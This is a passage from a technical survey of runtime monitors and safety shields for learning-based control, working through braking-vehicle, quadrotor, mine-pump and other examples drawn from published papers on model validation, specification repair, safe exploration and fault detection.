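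This theorem certifies the present state but not the next one. As the vehicle rolls towards the wall, every transition passes because it isn't using its brakes. At each step, the theorem correctly implies that the vehicle hasn't hit the wall. A transition can fail only after the shield starts to brake at 25 m, which is 25 m too late.

A companion theorem concerns the safety proof's invariant, a condition that every round of the model preserves. If the invariant holds and the controller monitor accepts an action, the invariant will still hold in the next state, provided that the physics follows the model.

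Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor* to handle physics that deviates from the model by a limited amount. Before each action takes effect, the prediction monitor checks whether any deviation within the limit could break the invariant before the next control cycle. This is the worst-case shield applied to one cycle at a time. If the prediction monitor accepted the last action and the real deviation was within the limit, the system is still safe when the model monitor raises its alarm. The designer has to supply this limit, and without it Mitsch and Platzer cannot guarantee safety.

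### A correct proof about the wrong ball

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives an example in which the proof is correct and the model is wrong. The model describes a ball that loses no speed when it bounces. A theorem prover can show that the ball never rises above its starting height. The model monitor includes the condition

$$2g(x^+ - x) = v^2 - (v^+)^2$$

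where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $x$ is the height and $v$ is the velocity. A real ball might hit the ground at 5 m/s and leave it at 4 m/s. The height is zero both before and after the bounce, so the left side is 0, but the right side is 9, and the monitor reports a failure.

The real ball is still in no danger of rising above its starting height. A failed model check means only that the proof no longer applies, not that something bad will happen. An overly exact model will therefore trigger many unnecessary fallbacks, which is a problem if the fallback action is disruptive, such as an emergency stop.

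Mitsch and Platzer address this by adding the expected disturbances to the model, proving safety again, and generating new monitors from that proof. This also prevents the mismatch in tolerance between the monitor and the shield that arises when engineers loosen only the monitor. If the tolerance is part of the model, the controller monitor becomes stricter as the model monitor becomes more lenient.

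### Bad decisions and bad predictions

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) shows that a system can recover more easily from a bad controller decision than from a wrong model. The system can discard a bad decision before it reaches the actuators, but it can detect a wrong model only from physical effects that have already happened.

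They define fallback control as any program whose outputs would all pass the controller monitor. They prove that if the invariant holds and fallback control replaces a rejected action, the invariant still holds after the next step, as long as the physics follows the model.

The theorem about model failures is much weaker than it may appear. If the transition from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$ fails the check, the theorem guarantees that fallback control would have preserved the invariant had it acted from $s_i$. But the system is already in $s_{i+1}$ when the monitor detects the failure. The guarantee also assumes that the physics follows the model after the fallback starts, even though the observed transition has just contradicted it.

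With a control cycle of 0.1 seconds, the vehicle's model monitor would compare a predicted speed of 19.2 m/s with a measured speed of 19.6 m/s at about 23 m from the wall. The mismatch triggers an alarm within one cycle of the first braking, but the fallback action is full braking, which the vehicle is already doing.

### Noisy sensors and slow drift

A monitor has to allow for measurement errors, and this allowance can hide a gradual change. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, and the model assumes that this speed is constant. If each measurement can be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, two successive measurements can differ by 0.2 without contradicting the model.

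Suppose the measurements are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Each differs from the previous one by only 0.15, so a monitor that compares successive pairs accepts them all. But no constant speed fits both the first and the last, because the first means that the true speed is at most 0.6 and the last means that it is at least 0.7. Mitsch and Platzer therefore describe a monitor that keeps a range of possible true values and narrows it with each measurement, so it doesn't need to store earlier measurements.

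In simulations, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect. For a water tank with an uncertain sensor, 6 to 7% of the classifications were wrong in each direction. The proofs assume that the sensor's error never exceeds the stated bound.

### Keeping several models and deleting the wrong ones

With a single model, a failed check shows that the model is wrong but not what to use in its place. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. Let $M_t$ be the set of candidates that remain at time $t$. The learner may choose only from

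$$A_t = \{\,a : a \text{ passes the controller monitor of every } m \in M_t\,\}$$

After the action, it deletes every candidate that cannot explain the result:

$$M_{t+1} = \{\,m \in M_t : (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \text{ passes the model monitor of } m\,\}$$

Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the original candidate models is accurate. The accurate model is always consistent with what happens, so the learner never deletes it. Every permitted action therefore passes that model's controller monitor, and the model's safety proof shows the action is safe.

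The theorem also requires at least one permitted action in every state the system reaches. This could fail even if every candidate model has a safe action. For example, one model of an obstacle might require the car to swerve left and another might require it to swerve right. The worst-case calculation described earlier would keep the car away from such a state, but checking each model separately does not, so the designer needs another way to ensure that a permitted action always exists.

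A second version of the algorithm performs experiments. With a chosen probability, it picks an action for which the candidate models predict different results, provided the action is safe under all of them. If every state has such an action to refute each wrong candidate, the set of candidates shrinks to the accurate model with probability one.

The bridge example from the previous section violates this condition because crossing is the only informative action. The algorithm would keep both candidates and never let the vehicle cross.

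### Three candidates for the brakes

Suppose the vehicle's designer has three candidates for the braking rate. The vehicle is 200 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s.

| Candidate rate | Braking must start at | Predicted speed after one second of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 12 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 14 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 16 m/s |

While all three candidates remain, the vehicle has to brake at 50 m. Rolling on provides no information because every candidate predicts an unchanged speed. Under full braking, each candidate predicts a different speed, and braking is safe under all three, so the experimenting version of the algorithm can brake for one second immediately. If the speedometer then shows 12 m/s, the monitor deletes the two candidates that predict weaker braking. The vehicle can then return to 20 m/s and wait until 25 m to brake.

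The test takes longer with a noisy speedometer. If each reading can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the measured change in speed can be wrong by 1 m/s. The test can then fail to rule out a wrong candidate whose prediction is within 2 m/s of the true change, so the vehicle has to brake for more than one second to distinguish neighbouring candidates.

Now suppose the true rate is 3 m/s², which no candidate matches. After one second of full braking, the speedometer shows 17 m/s, so the monitor deletes every candidate and no guarantee remains. Platzer describes the method as working for possible models that are "not all wrong", which excludes this case.

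The permission rule also fails when no models remain. It permits any action that is safe in every remaining model, so with no models left it permits every action. A real system therefore needs a separate rule for an empty set, such as "brake fully". If the test happened at 200 m, this rule works, because the vehicle needs about 48 m to stop from 17 m/s and still has more than 180 m left. If the vehicle braked for the first time at 50 m, it would hit the wall at 10 m/s.

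Exact candidates can also be too easy to refute. If the true rate is 5 m/s², all three fail, although a shield that assumed 4 would have been safe. If the designer instead used the lower bounds "at least 8", "at least 6" and "at least 4", a true rate of 5 would leave the last candidate in place. But a true rate of 8 is consistent with all three bounds, so the vehicle would have to keep braking at 50 m. Ranges that don't overlap, such as 4 to 6, 6 to 8, and 8 or more, avoid both problems, though a true rate of 3 would still refute them all.

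Another weakness is that the algorithm never restores a deleted model. Suppose the test on a dry road leaves only the 8 m/s² candidate, and the vehicle then reaches a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The shield will brake at 25 m, as it did with one fixed model. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because no single candidate was accurate on both roads.

### Results with several models

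Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control that had to avoid hitting the car in front. An unknown factor multiplied the effect of each acceleration command. The factor stayed constant within an episode but could change between episodes.

Over 1,000 training episodes, the method with several models had no safety violations. It also had 204 fewer crashes and earned considerably more reward than an earlier algorithm by the same researchers, which relies on a single model.

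The experiment produced no violations, as the theorem predicts when the candidates include the true factor, so it doesn't show how the method performs when the true factor is missing. The comparison still measures how much harm a single wrong model can cause. The simulation used a simplified, discrete version of the models, and the researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the formal proofs do not cover the code they ran.

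In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection with another car in it and then avoid a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The pedestrian could stay on the sidewalk or step into the road. When the car finished one part of the task, the algorithm restored the full set of models for the next part.

Restoring the models partly solves the wet-road problem. The vehicle could restore all three candidate braking models whenever the road surface changed, but it would have to detect the change and be in a state that is safe under all three. At 20 m/s, that means being at least 50 m from the wall.

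Fulton and Platzer also provide a library of transformations that create new candidate models, such as by inserting a measured value for an unknown parameter, adding a disturbance, or turning a stationary obstacle into a moving one. Each transformation changes the safety proof together with the model. This takes a lot of computation, so it is easiest to do before the system runs.

### Repairing the specification during a run

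If every prepared model has failed, the system needs a new one. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that changes the shield's assumptions while the system is running. The shield's specification has the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system will provide these guarantees". It is written in GR(1), a restricted logic that lets software compute a shield efficiently.

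For example, the guarantees for a mine pump require it to run after the water has been high, to prevent flooding, and to stay off after methane has been detected, to prevent an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees require opposite actions, and the original shield has no correct response.

The method proceeds as follows:

1. An environment checker compares each observation with the assumptions.
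2. If an assumption fails, the system pauses the learning agent's normal operation.
3. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they are consistent with the observed trace.
4. A second program checks whether a controller can still provide all the guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
5. If no controller can, the learning program weakens the guarantees as well.
6. The software builds a new shield from the repaired specification, and the agent continues.

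For the mine, the repair requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The researchers also wanted the high water to be cleared eventually, which is impossible if methane is always present. They therefore assumed that two consecutive steps without methane will occur again and again.

A soundness theorem establishes that the repaired assumptions fit the observed trace, that some controller can provide the repaired guarantees whenever those assumptions hold, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees become stricter. The current state is inside the new winning region, so the shield has a permitted action when the agent resumes.

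This theorem allows the repair to give up some of the original protection. The mine's new specification allows a higher risk of flooding to avoid an explosion. That may be the right choice, but the theorem doesn't establish which danger is worse. People can read the repaired rules to see what has changed, but this helps only if someone reviews them before the change matters.

The researchers tested the method on the mine and on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. They trained each agent under the original assumptions and then changed the environment to violate one of those assumptions. In Seaquest, oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached a certain level.

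| Task and design | Success after the change | Average reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mine, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Mine, fixed shield with both guarantees | 0% | −747 |
| Mine, shield repaired during the run | 100% | −765 |
| Mine, fixed controller built from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| Seaquest, no shield | 0% | 0 |
| Seaquest, fixed shield | 0% | 0 |
| Seaquest, shield repaired during the run | 100% | 59 |
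| Seaquest, shield built from a specification repaired in advance | 100% | 76 |

The repaired shields succeeded where those left unchanged failed. In the mine, the learning agent with a repaired shield also earned much more reward than the fixed controller that followed the same rules. The difference between the two successful Seaquest shields was small compared with the variation between training runs.

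"Success" here means satisfying the repaired guarantees, so the 100% for the mine does not mean that the pump always ran after high water, as the original specification required. The experiments cover only two tasks with one type of change in each, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would find an acceptable repair elsewhere.

### What makes the pause safe

The main description of the method does not specify a safe action between the violation and the new shield. Both test environments are simulations that advance in discrete steps, so a program can calculate a repair between two steps. A real mine would keep filling with water during the calculation. The researchers acknowledge that repairs can become a computational bottleneck when specifications are large or violations are frequent.

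A pause also weakens the soundness result in practice. The theorem guarantees that the state at the end of the observed trace is in the new winning region. If the physical state changes during the calculation, the system has to check the new state too, and it may need another repair.

For the vehicle, pausing the controller could mean repeating the last command, in which case a five-second repair at 20 m/s would use up 100 m. Pausing could also mean full braking, which helps only if the vehicle has not yet passed the point of no return. The pause is therefore safe only if the chosen action stays safe under the true dynamics until the repair is finished, and the old specification was wrong about those dynamics.

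In the mine, switching the pump off avoids an explosion, but the water continues to rise. How long the pump can stay off depends on the inflow and the remaining space. The specification includes neither quantity, only whether the water is high.

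## Learning the dynamics while the shield is running

A system with a list of candidate models changes its model only when an observation contradicts a candidate. If it instead estimates its dynamics from every measurement, the shield's model improves throughout the run, but an estimate based on a few measurements can be worse than the cautious guess it replaces. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) therefore combines a shield that uses a learned model with a monitor that tracks how well the latest data still support that model.

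### Estimating what the model leaves out

Fisac and colleagues write the dynamics as a known function $f$ with an unknown disturbance $d$ inside it:

$$\dot x = f(x, u, d(x))$$

Here $x$ is the state, $\dot x$ is its rate of change and $u$ is the action. The disturbance covers everything the designer's model omits. It is a fixed function of the state, so it has the same value whenever the system returns to a given state.

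Their test system is a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, which learns to fly up and down. Its state consists of its altitude $x_1$ and vertical speed $x_2$:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = k_T u + g + k_0 + d(x)$$

The action $u$ is the thrust, from 0 to 1, and $g$ is $-9.8$ m/s². The researchers measured the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ on the ground with a scale. If the known part predicts an upward acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and the quadrotor accelerates at 0.1 m/s², the disturbance in that state is $-0.4$ m/s².

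Such measurements cover only the states the quadrotor has visited. To estimate the disturbance elsewhere, Fisac and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points jointly follow a normal distribution. The designer chooses how strongly the values at two points are correlated, usually more strongly the closer the points are. A measurement at one altitude and speed therefore narrows the estimate for similar altitudes and speeds, and hardly affects the rest. For every state, the process gives a mean $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, from which the shield gets its bound:

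$$\hat D(x) = [\,\bar d(x) - z\sigma(x),\; \bar d(x) + z\sigma(x)\,]$$

With $z = 1.96$, the bound contains the true disturbance in any given state with 95% probability if the Gaussian process describes $d$ well.

The shield then plans for the worst disturbance within the bound. Because the state is continuous, Fisac and colleagues solve a differential equation instead of calculating backward as on a grid world. The solution, a *safety function* $V(x)$, gives the smallest margin to a violation that the system will ever have if the shield acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as the bound allows. If the margin is the distance to the floor or ceiling, $V = 0.2$ means that the quadrotor can always stay at least 20 cm from both. The safe set contains the states where $V$ is zero or more.

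### Where the bound has to be right

An ordinary shield of this kind lets the learning controller act while $V > 0$ and takes over at $V = 0$. The usual proof assumes the bound on the disturbance is correct everywhere, but Fisac and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. Suppose the bound contains the true disturbance in every state where $V$ equals some number $\alpha \ge 0$. If the system starts with $V \ge \alpha$ and the shield acts in time, $V$ can never fall below $\alpha$, because the system would first have to pass through those states, and the safe action prevents it from doing so.

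For example, the quadrotor might be at $V = 0.5$, while the bound is wrong wherever $V < 0.3$ but right wherever $V = 0.4$. The shield can keep the quadrotor safe by intervening at $V = 0.4$. If it waits until $V = 0$, the quadrotor will already have entered the region where the model is wrong. The partly correct model is therefore useful only if something indicates when the shield should intervene early.

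Ideally, the monitor would calculate the probability that such a level exists between the present state and the edge of the safe set. That requires the joint probability that the bound is right at many points, and the numerical methods that Fisac and colleagues cite can handle only about 25 points efficiently. For real-time use they propose a simpler quantity, the probability that the bound is right in the current state, given all the data so far:

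$$\lambda(x) = \Pr\big(d(x) \in \hat D(x) \mid \text{data}\big)$$

The learning controller may act only if both conditions hold:

$$V(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda(x) > \lambda_0$$

Otherwise, the system takes the safe action. The shield checks the first condition, and a model monitor checks the second, using a threshold $\lambda_0$ that the designer chooses.

Suppose the shield bounds the disturbance at $\pm 1.96$ m/s², based on an estimated mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. If new measurements shift the mean to 1 with the same standard deviation, the probability that the disturbance is within the bound falls from 95% to 83%. If the mean shifts to 1.5, the probability falls to 68%, and a monitor with a threshold of 80% triggers the safe action. The estimated mean is still inside the bound, so this monitor can react before any measurement contradicts the model.

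Calculating a new safe set can take seconds or minutes, and the monitor also protects the system during that time. Until the new set is ready, the system follows the safe policy from the old calculation, even though the monitor has just detected a reason to doubt that calculation. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by having the shield choose the action with the greatest predicted increase in $V$, although the proof only requires an action that keeps $V$ from falling.

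The simpler check has a weaker guarantee. With probability at least $\lambda(x)$, the safe action keeps $V$ from falling at that moment. Fisac and colleagues note that this does not ensure safety over the whole run, and call the check a useful heuristic.

### How long a valid model stays valid

A bound that is right in the current state may be wrong in the next one. Fisac and colleagues calculate how long it is certain to remain right:

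$$\Delta t = \frac{m}{(L_d + L_{\hat D})\, C_f}$$

The margin $m$ is the distance from the true disturbance to the nearest edge of the bound. $C_f$ is the highest speed at which the state can change. The Lipschitz constants $L_d$ and $L_{\hat D}$ limit how much the disturbance and the bound can change per unit of distance between states. In a time $\Delta t$, the state moves by at most $C_f \Delta t$, so the disturbance and the edge of the bound approach each other by at most $(L_d + L_{\hat D})\,C_f\Delta t$. The bound stays correct as long as this amount is less than $m$.

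With a margin of 0.3, constants $L_{\hat D}$ and $L_d$ that add up to 0.5, and a speed limit of 2, the learned bound is certain to hold for $0.3/(0.5 \cdot 2) = 0.3$ seconds. The designer can calculate $L_{\hat D}$ from the learned bound, but $L_d$ describes the unknown function and has to come from elsewhere. If the two constants actually add up to 1, the bound is certain to hold for only 0.15 seconds. The margin is also uncertain, because the system has only noisy measurements of the true disturbance.

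### Three flights with a quadrotor

In the first experiment, the quadrotor started in mid-air with a controller that had learned nothing. Its task was to alternate between altitudes of 1.5 m and 0.1 m without touching the floor or the 2.8 m ceiling. The shield assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, and the monitor was off.

The controller let the quadrotor fall. At the edge of the safe set, the shield applied full thrust, and the quadrotor hovered just above the floor. For a while the shield kept intervening, which slowed learning because the controller could not observe the results of its own commands. After about 40 seconds the quadrotor climbed under the controller's commands, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target. The quadrotor never crashed, so a shield with a fixed, sufficiently wide bound was enough here.

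The second experiment shows how learning can make a shield less safe. The quadrotor began with the same wide bound, recorded 10 seconds of flight, and then spent about two seconds calculating a new bound and safe set. The new set was too large because it was based on too little data. Soon the measured disturbances repeatedly came close to the edge of the new bound, the monitor's confidence fell, and the safe action kept the quadrotor away from the ground several times. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first. After that, the monitor triggered no more interventions. Throughout, the quadrotor had stayed within the safe set that the calculation eventually settled on.

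The third experiment tested a disturbance that was absent from the earlier data. A lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path, with a fixed bound of 2 m/s² in either direction. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a floor fan that pointed sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. Staying level in the wind used some of the rotors' capacity, which affected vertical flight in a way the model did not include.

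Without the monitor, the quadrotor hit the ground several times, and again when its path next led into the airflow. With the monitor, it detected the mismatch near the floor, climbed away and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight. Both flights used the same kind of shield and neither recalculated the safe set, so the comparison isolates the monitor's contribution.

### What two flights can show

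Fisac and colleagues describe one flight with the monitor and one without, and report no repeats. These flights show that a shield can fail when its bound is wrong and that a monitor can prevent the failure on real hardware, but they are too few to estimate how often the monitor would succeed. Even if it prevented a crash in only half of such flights, it would have a 50% chance of succeeding in a single trial. The controllers were also learning during the flights, so the two runs could have differed for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

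The fan's placement made the monitor's task easier. The airflow was weaker higher up, so the quadrotor met a mild disturbance before a dangerous one, which served as an early warning. It could also escape by climbing. A sudden gust just above the floor would have offered neither advantage.

The flight is evidence that the monitor can work outside the conditions of its proof, but it doesn't confirm the theorem. The theorem treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state, and switching on the fan changed the disturbance in states the quadrotor had already visited. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process when conditions change slowly, which doesn't cover a fan that starts abruptly.

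Fisac and colleagues assume, to simplify their explanation, that the disturbance does not depend on the action, but for the vehicle from the earlier sections it does. The error in its predicted deceleration is $4u$, where $u$ is the fraction of full braking, so the measured error is zero while the vehicle rolls without braking. A Gaussian process that takes only the state as input would predict an error near zero with less and less uncertainty, and the shield would again brake too late. Fisac and colleagues say their theory can be adapted to disturbances that depend on the action. The predicted error under braking would then remain uncertain until the vehicle had braked.

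### Dynamic shielding

The dynamic shield of Waga and colleagues also learns its model, but without a separate check on it. To build this model, a finite automaton, the algorithm first arranges all recorded runs in a tree, with a branch for every different sequence of actions. It then merges points in the tree whose recorded futures do not contradict each other. If moving forward from one point led to a crash, the shield will also block that move at every point merged with it.

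With little data, there is rarely evidence that two points differ, so the standard algorithm merges points that are different and blocks safe actions. Waga and colleagues therefore require two points to share a sufficiently long recorded continuation before the algorithm may merge them. The required length tends to fall as the runs get longer.

The dynamic shield differs from Fisac and colleagues' method mainly in how it treats missing data. Their Gaussian process has a wide margin of error where data are scarce, which makes their shield cautious there. The dynamic shield counts an untried action as safe unless a merged point provides evidence against it. Its theorem guarantees safety only once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. Waga and colleagues argue that training eventually produces such an automaton if the learner tries every action the shield permits and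 its runs are long enough to reach every state. They also assume that the system responds deterministically once the actions of the controller and the environment are fixed, and that the shield can observe both.

The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs for each task and method. In all seven, the dynamic shield led to the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on average. In a car-racing task, it reduced them by about 77% compared with ordinary learning. In a grid world with a second robot that moved at random, the number fell only from about 7,000 to 5,600. Controllers trained with the shield in that task also completed only 73% of test episodes without undesired behaviour, compared with 80% after ordinary learning, possibly because the shield had blocked some useful exploration.

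These numbers are good for training in a simulator, but 5,600 episodes with undesired behaviour would be unacceptable for most real machines. The dynamic shield corrects its model when new data contradict it, but it has no alarm that makes the system act more cautiously until the correction is complete.

### Repairing the controller from monitored violations

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use a monitor without a shield. The monitor's reports become training data for a better controller. The controller is a neural network, and a second network learns a *barrier function* $B$, which is meant to prove that the controller is safe. A valid barrier function is at least zero in all starting states and negative in all unsafe states. While it is at least zero, it must also satisfy

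$$\dot B(x) + B(x) \ge 0$$

so it may fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. If all three conditions hold everywhere, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Since the dynamics are unknown, nobody can check the conditions everywhere. The monitor checks them in the states it observes, and estimates $\dot B$ from successive observations. Suppose $B$ falls from 1 to 0.85 in 0.1 seconds. Its rate of change is $-1.5$, and $-1.5 + 1$ is negative, so the monitor reports a failure even though $B$ is still positive. A second version of the monitor estimates how soon a condition could fail, given a limit on acceleration. The learning algorithm then retrains both networks on the reported states.

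In the main test, a simulated delivery drone had to avoid 1,024 other drones. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 flights, retrained the networks, and evaluated the result on 50 more.

| Controller | States reported for retraining | Share of time in safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% |
| Repaired from collisions only | 878 | 96.61% |
| Repaired from collisions and failed barrier conditions | 548 | 99.13% |

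The barrier function made the data more useful, since the better controller needed fewer reported states. But the percentages measure the share of flight time spent in safe states, not the share of flights that were safe, so a 120-second flight at 99.13% still spends about one second in an unsafe state.

Yu and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee a repaired controller is safe. It could in principle be worse than the original, although this never happened in their experiments. The method needs a way to run the system repeatedly and let it fail, and an initial controller that is already fairly good, with a safety rate of perhaps 90%. It can improve the next flight, but the monitor does not prevent a collision in the current one.

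### Exploration without violations

Other researchers want the system to learn without any violations. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) presents an algorithm for this. As with a worst-case shield, the designer starts with a model that gives a set of possible next states, which must include the true one. The algorithm calculates the largest set of state-action pairs that are safe under this model, and the system explores only those. The new data make the model more precise, so the safe set can grow, and the process repeats until neither improves.

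The safe set can grow only if data from inside it provides information about states outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that this requires a continuity assumption, and they use a Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose the system has observed the result of one action, and a second action differs from it by 0.1. With $L = 2$, the two results can differ by at most 0.2, so the algorithm deletes every predicted result of the second action that is more than 0.2 from the observed one. Doing this step exactly involves solving an NP-hard problem, for which no efficient algorithm is known, and Yang and colleagues use an approximation that sometimes deletes less than it could.

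The reported experiments had no violations on three simulated control tasks. This follows from the setup, because the initial sets were centred on the true next states and the Lipschitz constant was not set too low. The experiments are more informative about how the amount of exploration depended on prior knowledge. The table shows the results for an object that accelerates along a line. The true Lipschitz constant of its dynamics is about 1.73, and in the standard setting the designer knows the dynamics exactly within a radius of 2 around the resting state.

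| Prior knowledge | Rounds of exploration | Share of the largest possible safe set found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setting, $L = 1.73$ | 8 | 100% |
| $L = 1.90$ | 10 | 100% |
| $L = 2.00$ | 2 | 1.08% |
| $L = 2.50$ | 1 | 0.84% |
| Dynamics known within a radius of 1 | 2 | 0.44% |
| Dynamics known only at rest | 1 | 0.04% |

Overestimating the constant by 10% added two rounds, but a 16% overestimate stopped exploration almost completely. On a second task, a pendulum, the method found only about half of the largest possible safe set even in the standard setting.

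When the true constant is unknown, Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value and lowering it until exploration succeeds, but never below the true value. This advice is hard to follow because successful exploration doesn't show that the constant is still high enough. If it is too low, the algorithm may delete the true result of an action, and the shield could then permit a violation.

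Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, prove a similar result for systems that cannot return to a starting point between attempts. Their method maintains a set of possible dynamics, again based on Gaussian processes. It chooses a plan that is safe under every member of the set and reaches an informative state under at least one. If the system reaches that state, it collects the planned data. If it ends up elsewhere, the deviation shows that the member that predicted it would get there was wrong.

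With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies its constraints throughout and learns the dynamics to a chosen precision in finite time, though noise limits how fine that precision can be. This probability covers all states and updates together, which is a much stronger guarantee than a separate 95% for each state. If the bound held with 95% probability in each of 20 independent states, it would hold in all 20 only 36% of the time. Neighbouring states in a Gaussian process are correlated, so the real drop is smaller, but separate probabilities alone don't give a guarantee for a whole trajectory.

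This guarantee also requires more prior knowledge. The designer must know a safe set to start from, a bound on the noise, and, for each component of the state, a bound $B_i$ on how irregular the true dynamics can be. The half-width of the confidence interval is $\sqrt{\beta_i}\,\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation and $\sqrt{\beta_i}$ equals $B_i$ plus a term that depends on the data and on $\delta$. If the designer underestimates $B_i$, every interval may be too narrow from the beginning.

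Even with correct assumptions, the system can find a safe plan only if a continuous series of safe plans connects that plan to one it already knows. It cannot find a safe route that lies beyond an untested bridge, as in the example of the two worlds.

### Testing the smoothness assumption

If the assumed Lipschitz constant $L$ is too high, exploration stops early, so the error is noticeable without a monitor. Detecting that $L$ is too low takes a monitor that compares observed transitions. If two transitions start a distance $r$ apart and their results differ by more than $Lr$, then $L$ is too low. When measurements are noisy, the monitor has to allow for the largest possible error in both results.

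Suppose the designer assumes that increasing the brake command by one tenth changes the deceleration by at most 1 m/s². The vehicle tries commands of 0.3 and 0.4 and measures decelerations of 1 and 3 m/s². The difference is twice the assumed limit, so the monitor can raise an alarm and the shield can return to the wider bound it had before learning. But the shield has already used the wrong constant to permit both commands, and the vehicle must still have enough room to stop under the wider bound.

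## When the combination acts in time, and when it fails

A vehicle that discovers an error in its model still has to act before the collision becomes unavoidable. Suppose a mismatch starts at some moment. The monitor needs time to raise its alarm, the system needs time to choose a response, and the response needs time to take effect. If $T_{\text{left}}$ is the time from the start of the mismatch to the point of no return, an adequate response prevents the violation only if

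$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{respond}} < T_{\text{left}}$$

For example, a leak in the brake line might halve the vehicle's braking rate to 4 m/s² while it rolls towards the wall at 20 m/s. If the leak starts 200 m from the wall, the vehicle reaches the point of no return, at 50 m, 7.5 seconds later. Suppose a pressure sensor lets the monitor detect the leak in 3 seconds, the software takes another 0.5 seconds to choose full braking, and the brakes respond at once. The vehicle then stops with 80 m to spare. If the leak starts at 100 m, the vehicle reaches the point of no return after only 2.5 seconds, before braking begins. It starts braking 30 m from the wall and hits it at 12.6 m/s, although the monitor and the shield both worked as designed.

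The right side of the inequality depends on the true dynamics, so the designer can only estimate it or put a lower bound on it. The quadrotor near the floor fan had enough time to climb away. But if a danger gives no early sign, the alarm comes too late no matter how fast the computer is.

### Safe controllability

Control theorists have an exact version of the timing condition for *discrete-event systems*, which move between states when events such as "valve opens" occur. This version uses the order of events instead of time in seconds.

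Paoli and Lafortune (2005), in *Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems*, require a monitor to detect a fault before the system executes any of a given set of forbidden sequences. Timely detection is not enough if the controller can no longer intervene. Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune (2008), in *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems*, therefore define *safe controllability*. Write $f$ for the fault, $\sigma$ for the observation that reveals it, $z$ for an event that the controller can block, and $\xi$ for a forbidden sequence. Whenever a trace contains a fault followed by a forbidden sequence, the events must come in this order:

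$$f \;\rightarrow\; \sigma \;\rightarrow\; z \;\rightarrow\; \xi$$

The controller can then block $z$ after the fault has come to light, and the forbidden sequence never happens.

One example is a hydraulic system with a pump, several valves and a pressure sensor. In normal operation, the controller opens a valve, starts the pump, stops the pump and closes the valve. The valve can stick closed, and running the pump against closed valves is unsafe. The sensor reads high pressure whenever the valves are closed, so if the reading stays high after the command to open, the valve must be stuck. The pump has not started yet, and the controller can prevent the forbidden event directly by blocking the start command. It then switches to a second controller, prepared in advance, that opens a safety valve and runs the pump through a different valve.

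Small changes to this design would make it fail. If the sensor responded only while the pump was running, the monitor would detect the fault too late. If a timer started the pump automatically, the monitor would detect the fault in time but the controller would have nothing to block.

Engineers can check safe controllability before the system runs, using an algorithm from Paoli and colleagues. The algorithm needs a model that already contains the fault and everything the system might do afterwards, so it can't help with a fault that nobody anticipated. The definition of safe controllability also considers the order of events but not the time between them. A start command that follows the sensor reading by one millisecond satisfies the definition, even if the controller needs ten milliseconds to block it.

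*Prognosis*, the prediction of a fault, can give the controller more time. *Combining Online Diagnosis and Prognosis for Safe Controllability* (2021) shows that some systems meet the condition only if the controller can act on both diagnosis and prognosis. A vehicle could be such a system if its brake pads wear predictably but its brake line can leak without warning.

### The price of few false alarms

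A monitor can always react sooner if its designer accepts more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou et al., 2021) surveys the mathematics of this trade-off. The monitor reads noisy samples that follow one probability distribution, $f_0$, until some unknown moment and another, $f_1$, afterwards. It should report the change quickly but rarely raise a false alarm.

The standard method, *CUSUM*, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. For each sample $x_n$, it calculates how much better $f_1$ explains the sample than $f_0$ does, and updates the total $W$:

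$$\ell(x_n) = \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}, \qquad W_n = \max\big(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\big)$$

Before the change, $\ell$ is negative on average, so the total stays near zero. After the change, $\ell$ is positive on average, so the total climbs until it reaches a threshold and triggers the alarm. The average climb per sample is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D$, which measures how much information each sample carries about the change.

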